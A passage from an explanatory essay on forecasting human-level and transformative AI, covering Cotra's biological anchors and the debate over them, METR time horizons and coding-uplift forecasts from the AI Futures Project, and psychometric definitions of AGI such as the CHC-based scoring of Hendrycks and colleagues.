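The neural network anchors, which have 65% of the weight, use the brain to estimate the size of the model. Cotra assumed that the model would do about as much computing as a brain in each "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes about three or four words in that time. She then estimated how many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) a network of that size would have, and how many training examples it would need.

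The biggest unknown was how long each training example has to be. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, meaning roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. One sentence can be enough to test a change to a model that answers true-or-false questions, but testing a change to one that is learning to run a company might take months. Her short horizons last up to 17 minutes of subjective time, her medium ones up to 12 days and her long ones up to 32 years.

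The genome anchor also uses the brain's speed, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Each training example then takes years, just as it takes much of a lifetime in evolution to find out whether a new gene helps.

To address cost, Cotra extrapolated three trends. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it fell by a factor of a million. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country, and that better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

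The combined result was an 8% chance that training would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Other defensible inputs gave very different answers. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a review of several forecasts, notes that her most conservative settings gave a 2% chance by 2036 and her most aggressive ones gave 45%.

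### A worked example

A simplified version with round numbers shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose the model performs 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, ten times Carlsmith's best guess. It needs 10¹⁴ training examples, each lasting 30,000 subjective seconds, or about eight hours. Training then takes

10¹⁶ × 10¹⁴ × 3 × 10⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ operations,

which is Cotra's figure for the medium horizon. Suppose also that the biggest project of 2025 can afford 10²⁷. The required training is 30 million times too big, so what developers can afford must double about 25 times.

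Spending that doubles every two years contributes half a doubling a year. Hardware contributes 0.4, and algorithms add another 0.4 if they halve the requirement every two and a half years. The total is 1.3 doublings a year, or annual growth of about 2.5 times. At that rate, 25 doublings take 19 years, and the training becomes affordable in 2044. Cotra's own median is later, partly because her trends eventually reach their limits.

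Although the model is named after biology, its forecast depends at least as much on assumptions about economics and engineering. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain changes the date by only two and a half years, and even the 10,000-fold difference between the top and bottom of Carlsmith's main range changes it by only about ten. But if the amount of computation developers can afford grows tenfold every year instead of 2.5-fold, the date moves from 2044 to 2032 or 2033.

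### A quantity of computing, without a theory of thinking

Neither Carlsmith nor Cotra needed an account of how people think. Carlsmith counted signals without having to know what they mean. This helped because neuroscientists cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in a working brain. Cotra relied on training to find the software, so developers wouldn't have to understand it either. Her forecast came closest to psychology in its horizon length, which depends on whether a mind can learn long-term planning from short lessons.

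The amount of computation is also a poor measure of thought. Block's lookup-table machine does hardly any arithmetic, so it could converse like a person using far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Brain estimates don't settle most of the choices that a definition of human-level AI requires, such as which people the machine must match. A paralegal and a Nobel-winning physicist have brains of about the same size, so the method gives the same date for matching either. It therefore cannot distinguish Competent AGI from Expert AGI on the Levels of AGI grid.

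Cotra's official target was transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on society rather than by comparison with people. She counted a model as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could not do most human jobs might qualify if it was good enough at research. Karnofsky, who summarizes her model in *Forecasting Transformative AI* on his blog Cold Takes, focuses on AI that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

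However, this definition hardly affects the calculation. Epoch AI's guide suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same anchors for a somewhat different target. The forecast date is based on the size of a brain and the cost of training, and neither depends on whether the goal is to match people or to transform the economy. The date is when training becomes affordable, after which a company would still have to train the system and society would need time to change.

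### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, thought the approach was a mistake. He argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec's failed projection for 2010. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and found two of the arguments especially persuasive.

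Yudkowsky argues that nobody should use biological anchors at all. The brain shows how much computing one design uses, but the amount a machine needs depends on how well its designers understand the problem. He also argues that AI advances through unpredictable changes of approach rather than steady improvement in algorithms. Alexander's examples include the move from hand-written logical rules to Deep Blue's search through chess moves, and later to deep learning. Because another change could come at any time, Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did.

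Shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, Karnofsky defended the model against other sceptics in a November 2021 post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He argued that training one giant model is a brute-force way to build AI, so anyone who discovers a better way will get there sooner. He therefore treated Cotra's date as a rough upper limit.

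This defence supports the method but makes the forecast less informative, because an upper limit of 2050 is compatible with AI in 2027 and gives a funder no reason to plan for one date rather than the other. Cotra also published a median and a probability for each year, which many people used as a forecast. She also thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near future, because obstacles such as regulation could delay it.

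The choice mattered because Open Philanthropy, by Alexander's account, probably had most of the money in the field. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 post, Yudkowsky said he believed badly reasoned timelines had controlled its funding, and invited readers to prove him wrong.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, later found a more specific weakness, which Alexander described in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated that machine learning in 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and on the energy efficiency of a V100 chip. Most of these have nothing to do with learning algorithms and would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later. The estimate therefore contained very little information about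 AI in 2020, which supports Yudkowsky's argument that the anchors had no connection to what they were meant to measure.

### Running the model again

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. She put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had advanced surprisingly fast, and she had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough to produce transformative AI. Part of the ten-year change came from her adopting a less demanding definition of the term.

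In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put newer data from Epoch AI into Davidson's version and got about 2030.

Alexander traces most of the error to algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, but it tripled each year. Together with bigger training runs, this made effective computing grow 10.7-fold a year. In the worked example above, with the estimate of the brain unchanged, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the date from 2044 to 2035, and using the full 10.7-fold growth moves it to 2032.

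Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition systems, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, but not on a goal that nobody has reached. But Alexander points to later research in which algorithms improved faster on hard problems, where there was more left to discover. Even the unadjusted 16 months would have given 2040 in the worked example.

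Alexander concludes that the basic method worked. Progress came mainly from more computing power, as Cotra expected, and no new approach made her measurements irrelevant. He also defends the anchors, arguing that keeping only the one based on the human brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, rejects this. It argues that averaging reduces errors only when the method behind each estimate is sound, and that an anchor based mostly on worms' nervous systems is a sign that the method wasn't. It also argues that Yudkowsky's change of approach did happen, when developers began letting models do much more computing while answering a question, which brought large gains without the usual increase in training. Alexander considers this change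 too small to count.

Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. The dispute over method is harder to settle. Crox's result of 2030 agrees with many other current forecasts, but he already knew those forecasts, and a model with so many adjustable inputs can produce almost any date. His update tested the growth trends, not the claim that the brain can be used to estimate how much computing a machine needs. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the estimate from the brain could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand, because at the recent rate of growth such an error moves the date by only about three years.

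### What forecasters kept

Few forecasters now use estimates of the brain to predict a date. Sarma and colleagues call Cotra's model the most influential of its kind, but they object that nobody has shown that a certain amount of computing produces AGI. They also object that no independent group has systematically replicated the model. Epoch AI has since built a forecast that doesn't use biological reference points.

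The AI Futures Project keeps only one part of Cotra's model, the comparison between the effective computing that developers will have and the amount a given ability requires. But its target is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The project estimates the computing required from the length of the programming tasks that AI can already complete.

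## Forecasts built on measured trends in what AI can do

Some recent forecasts define their target by a hiring decision instead of using "human-level". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) call the AI Futures Project's target an "automated coder", meaning an AI that the leading company would choose over its human software engineers.

This definition avoids having to choose what share of tasks AI must do. If AI wrote 99% of a company's code but nothing could be released until engineers had done the other 1%, the company would keep its engineers. The definition also accounts for cost, since no company would give up its engineers for an AI it could not afford to run.

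The engineers in the comparison work without AI. A company might therefore prefer AI alone to engineers alone and still do best with both, so an automated coder need not make programmers useless. The comparison is hard to judge because no company has to choose between its engineers and its AI. Judges can see whether a robot has built a model Ferrari, but they would have to guess which of the two a company would keep.

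The project's two later milestones are harder to reach:

| Milestone | Standard | Reference human |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | The company's own engineers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | The best AI researchers in the world |
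| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The top experts in each field |

The last milestone doesn't involve a hiring decision and is close to the highest standard in the RAND report. The wording in the table comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). By November the group was writing "better than" top experts and leaving out "cognitive", but it also described this AI as able to automate all white-collar work, so the milestone probably still excludes physical jobs.

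OpenAI names its milestones after jobs too. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because this definition is based on tasks, a system could meet it without giving a company reason to lay anyone off.

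### Measuring tasks in human time

To forecast the automated coder, the AI Futures Project first used a measure called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where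 METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates or its own testers' times.

Each AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and b is 1. The model then has a 50% chance at a 12-hour task, an 80% chance at a 3-hour task and a 20% chance at a 48-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 3 hours.

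Human time can serve as the unit because researchers only need to know how long a person took to solve a problem, not how they solved it. The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is true on average, but human time leaves many differences in AI performance unexplained. For example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

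The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

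METR's reference human is a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. But the automated coder has to replace a company's own engineers, who know its code and remember why they wrote it that way, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what one of those engineers does in a day.

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, as about twelve. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

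METR added much longer tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

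### A worked example

A simple extrapolation needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and the horizon that an automated coder would have. Suppose that in May 2026 the best model has an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours, that this doubles every 4.5 months, and that an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. Then

2,000 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 645 ≈ 2^9.33, and 9.33 × 4.5 ≈ 42 months,

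so the automated coder arrives in November 2029. If it needs three work-years, the wait is 49 months. The table gives the wait in months for other doubling times.

| Doubling time | One work-year | Three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (the trend reported in November 2026) | 34 | 39 |
| 4 months (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | 37 | 44 |
| 4.5 months (Lifland, April 2026) | 42 | 49 |
| 5.5 months (both, before April) | 51 | 60 |
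| 6.4 months (the long-run trend) | 60 | 70 |

METR (2026) calculated the long-run figure of 196 days in January. At Lifland's doubling time, tripling the requirement adds seven months, while making each doubling one month slower adds nine. In April, Kokotajlo changed both assumptions, cutting his requirement from three work-years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In this example, his changes bring the date forward by 23 months. Changing only the doubling time would bring it forward by 16 months, and changing only the requirement would bring it forward by 9.

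The doubling time is also measured more reliably than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow, but an error of that size moves the date in the worked example by only five months.

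A bigger uncertainty is whether the doubling time will stay the same. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the wait for a one-year horizon would fall from 42 months to 28. After 45 months the horizon would be infinite, so a task's length would no longer limit whether AI could do it. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different forecasts.

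They also doubt the requirement, writing in August that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, and even whether any finite horizon would be enough. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. An AI could do year-long tasks of that kind and still be unable to decide what a company should build.

### How much AI speeds up engineers

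Because of these doubts, the AI Futures Project added a second method in August, which it now prefers. This method estimates coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The calculation is

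(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19 ≈ 2^4.25, and 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The endpoint matters less than it did before. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure from the project's full model, adds less than four months.

The current uplift matters more, but nobody has measured it well. Kokotajlo used estimates ranging from about 1.04 to 4. The automated coder would arrive in 2029 if the uplift is 1.2, and in September 2027 if it is 4.

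The low estimates come from an experiment in which METR compared how fast developers worked with and without AI. METR said in February 2026 that a growing number of developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too low.

The estimate of a 4x productivity gain comes from a survey of staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. In METR's own 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

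Kokotajlo's doubling time also relies on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. He accepts that staff probably overestimate uplift, but argues that a steady bias would not create such a steep trend. That is reasonable, but the bias could also have grown if staff became more enthusiastic about the product.

A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date to the other two. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, but the agreement is less encouraging than it would otherwise be because the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods.

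### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The writers considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The group's forecasts then moved earlier over the next eight months.

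| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August forecasts assume that companies move as fast as is technically feasible. Even so, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

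In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

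Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

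The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many test scores. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind") reports that the yearly gain on this index rose from about 15 points to 29, a 1.9-fold increase. For this ratio, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR found other evidence more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it to avoid helping competitors.

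METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called this substantially uncertain. From that figure, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

At the low end of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI causes 80% of the increase, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's low estimate therefore justifies hardly any change in the forecast, although its middle estimate justifies a large one.

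Lifland and colleagues used the 1.7 in several ways. In one, they kept only their model's simulated futures that matched it, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. This is the least convincing of their results, because the model gave 1.7 a very low probability and so may itself be wrong. They looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extended the trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which research to pursue, without assuming any further acceleration.

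### From software tasks to general ability

METR warns against treating its time horizons as a measure of general ability. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, because AI is much better at some tasks than others. In other fields METR has studied, horizons grew at similar exponential rates but from different levels. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although the graph's tasks are in software.

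Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the horizons are misleading even for work inside AI companies. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. He estimated METR-style 80% horizons from the models' general test scores and found them 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September, he estimated 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes.

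Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could do, an objection that Naam discusses. People have completed most of METR's tasks, but researchers also try things that turn out to be impossible. If a fifth of their requests were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon.

A 50% success rate is less sensitive to this problem. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, compared with roughly forty on METR's new tasks, so the gap is still large, at about 13-fold. Within OpenAI's work, agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

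If AI's performance on real work simply lags behind its performance on tests, the gap only delays the forecast. In the worked example, a starting horizon 13 times shorter adds 17 months, and one 33 times shorter adds 23. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, the assumed doubling time, which affects the forecast most, is too short, and the delay could be many years.

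Lifland and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research first, and the faster research then to produce AI that is good at everything else. Their forecast for top-expert-dominating AI therefore does not require software skill to carry over directly to law or medicine. The argument is weakest on judgement, because researchers have to decide what is worth trying, and developers cannot easily train AI on decisions that take months to prove right or wrong. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of METR's own job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

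## Scoring AI with tests made for people

Time horizons mostly measure software work, so they can't show whether an AI has a person's range of abilities. Psychologists have tested that range in people for more than a century. One definition of AGI now consists of a score on similar tests, and its list of abilities comes from a psychological theory.

### Abilities found in correlations

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, sorts mental abilities into levels. The bottom level contains many narrow abilities, such as linking two unrelated words in memory. The next level contains fewer, broader abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. Most versions put general intelligence at the top.

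Psychologists find the broad abilities by factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, history, mazes and rotating shapes in the mind. Vocabulary and history scores correlate at 0.6, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Maze and rotation scores also correlate at 0.6, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.3. Two broad abilities, one verbal and one spatial, would explain this pattern. The correlation between the two abilities would be 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, so people with more of one tend to have more of the other. Psychologists usually add general intelligence at the top because the broad abilities correlate in this way.

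This calculation would give the same two abilities whether people solved a maze by rotating a picture in their heads or by reasoning step by step in words. The two abilities might also appear because of schooling, since people who stayed at school longer know more words and more history.

Factor analysis also detects only differences between people. If everyone knew equally well that a glass bottle breaks on concrete, everyone would score the same on that knowledge, and no factor would represent it. A machine without that knowledge would still do very badly at kitchen work.

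CHC theory therefore describes how people's abilities vary but doesn't explain how they think. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) blurs this difference. Its abstract calls CHC theory the most empirically validated model of "human cognition", while the body of the paper calls it the most validated model of "human intelligence". The second description is easier to defend, because most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals have followed the theory's structure since about 2000. The theory still has critics, some of whom the paper cites.

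### The well-educated adult

The paper has 33 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten abilities, based on the broad abilities in CHC theory and weighted at 10% each. An AI that can do everything on the list scores 100% and counts as AGI.

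| Ability | Examples of what the AI has to do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document, correct typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates, work out a hidden sorting rule | 0% | 7% |
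| Working memory | Put made-up words in alphabetical order, answer questions about a film | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Rotate shapes mentally, generate a short video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, pick out a wrong note | 0% | 6% |
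| Speed | Copy text quickly, react to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

Each ability is divided into smaller parts. In reasoning, for example, four of the ten points are for induction, or finding the rule behind a set of examples. GPT-5 earned two of those four points. It also missed the one point for adaptation, which requires an AI to infer an unstated rule when told only whether each of its answers is right.

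Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test an AI by hand, using the best questions available at the time, which makes the definition harder for developers to game. But different people may arrive at different scores, so a forecaster who used the definition as a target would have to say who does the marking.

The reference human is also more accomplished than "well-educated adult" suggests. Sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many university graduates would get at least one of these wrong. According to the paper, a score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered everything tested, and having a degree would not be enough. But the standard does not combine the specialist knowledge of every educated person, which would make it superhuman.

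The definition also doesn't concern jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues call their target "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and leave out physical skills and specialist professional knowledge. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for machines that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Replacement AI is close to what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so a date for when AI will score 100% can't be used in place of a date from AI Impacts' surveys.

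Extrapolating the total score gives a different forecast from extrapolating the score for long-term memory storage. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the total rose 30 points in 29 months. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, and AGI would arrive in early 2029. But long-term memory storage did not improve at all between the two models, so on its own trend it would never reach its maximum score. The other abilities can't make up the difference, since several were already at or near their maximum.

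In October 2025 the paper called a score of 100% unlikely within a year. In August 2026 its website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for 2026 models, so it is hard to say how close the best models came to 100%.

### A score of 90% with no memory

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead. They imagine an AI that scores 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage. It would have a kind of amnesia, so its users would have to explain their work again in every conversation.

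A second AI could also get 90% by scoring nine points out of ten on each of the ten abilities. It would be slightly weak in every ability but not missing any. An employer would find the two AIs very different despite their equal totals.

One way to separate them is with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together (as fractions of the maximum) and takes the tenth root. The second AI still gets 90%, but the first gets zero because one of its scores is zero. GPT-5 would also get zero. That is too harsh for a system that many people find useful, but the geometric mean treats the ten abilities as parts of one machine, any of which can stop it working. The paper compares intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest components, which fits multiplication better than the addition the paper uses.

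The total score also depends on the choice to weight all the abilities equally. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, literacy and mathematics each counted double, and 50% if the three kinds of memory did instead. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

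This answers the objection when the aim is to describe an AI. The objection doesn't affect the definition of AGI either, because an AI that scores 100% has everything on the list, whatever the weights. The weights do matter to anyone who takes a score of 57% to mean that AI is 57% of the way to AGI.

### The same question, a different ability

A more basic objection is that the abilities found in people may not exist in machines. In the paper's own results, GPT-4 got no credit for recognising letters, which includes guessing the missing one in "do_r", but it got full marks for writing and two points out of three for reading comprehension. A person who couldn't recognise letters couldn't read or write, but GPT-4 could because language models receive text in chunks, often whole words, rather than individual letters. A letter test used to detect reading difficulties in children therefore measures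 something different in a language model.

Hendrycks and colleagues justify using a theory of human intelligence by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also cite research in which AI models trained with more computing did better on a wide variety of tests. This shows that some models, like some people, are better than others at most things, but not that a machine's abilities divide into the theory's ten groups.

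Their argument is a good reason to choose what to test based on human abilities. It is a weaker reason to expect a few questions about each ability to reveal as much about a machine as about a person, because scores that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines.

Another problem is that an AI may have trained on the test questions or on very similar ones, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions to see whether the score falls. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded to run his ARC puzzles, found evidence of such training in Google's Gemini 3 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The puzzles reach the AI as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. While solving one, Gemini 3 referred in its reasoning to the correct colours, although the testers had not mentioned ARC or said which number stood for which colour. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material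 in training. The foundation believes this partly explains why models now do well on its first two tests, even though the official questions are private.

Hendrycks and colleagues also object to what they call "capability contortions", in which an AI's strengths hide its weaknesses. For example, a model that can't store memories may reread months of documents every time it answers a question, and one that recalls facts unreliably may look them up online. The researchers consider these methods brittle and expensive, and no substitute for learning from experience.

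This definition comes closer than most to requiring that a machine work in a particular way, but its tests still consist of tasks. An AI that kept good notes could, for example, recall an address from earlier in the day. Longer tests would show whether the notes worked as well as a memory over months of use, without anyone having to look inside the machine. If they did, it would be hard to justify withholding the points. Block's lookup-table machine could also pass the written parts if its table covered the questions, so even this definition doesn't require a machine to think as people do.

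The list also leaves out much of human life. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes bodily skills and that their examples assume an English-speaking culture. Social ability is spread among other categories. Working out what another person knows is worth two points, and recognising emotions in faces is a small part of visual processing. An AI earns no points for caring about anyone, keeping its promises or being trustworthy with a child. These omissions fit the aim of measuring ability, since a very able person can be untrustworthy. But someone who hears that an AI has reached "human level" may assume the term covers these qualities too.

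### Google DeepMind's alternative

Five months later, Burnell and colleagues published Google DeepMind's framework, which also has ten categories. They cite *A Definition of AGI* among earlier efforts that they think don't cover the full range of human cognition or compare AI properly with people. They therefore propose giving people and machines the same tests.

The two lists divide the mind differently. Three of the ten abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list are kinds of memory, which together make up 30% of the total score. Burnell and colleagues use a single category for memory, because machines may have no equivalent of the human brain's separate short-term and long-term systems. They add categories for attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They leave out speed, which depends partly on hardware, and recommend measuring it separately.

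Burnell and colleagues also treat tools differently. They would test the whole system, because developers increasingly sell AI with tools built in. They recognise that tools can spoil a test, since searching the internet for a historical date doesn't test an AI's memory. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

Burnell and colleagues do not give creativity its own category. They say that people usually judge creative work by its novelty and quality, but that quality is subjective and both may simply be features of intelligent behaviour. They would instead test related abilities, such as producing many different ideas. The pencil question in *A Definition of AGI* is a similar test.

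Because the framework gives no total, a high score in one category can't hide a low one in another. Beating the median person in all ten categories is a good deal harder than being as good as the median person overall, because few people are above the median in everything. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5, like the verbal and spatial abilities in the example above, and scores followed a bell curve, one person in 11 would be.

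Burnell and colleagues profiled three imaginary systems and no real ones, because many of the tests did not exist. They found the biggest gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google DeepMind announced the framework together with a competition to build tests. Until people and machines have taken the tests, forecasters can use the framework to specify a target but not to measure how far away it is.

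### Games without instructions

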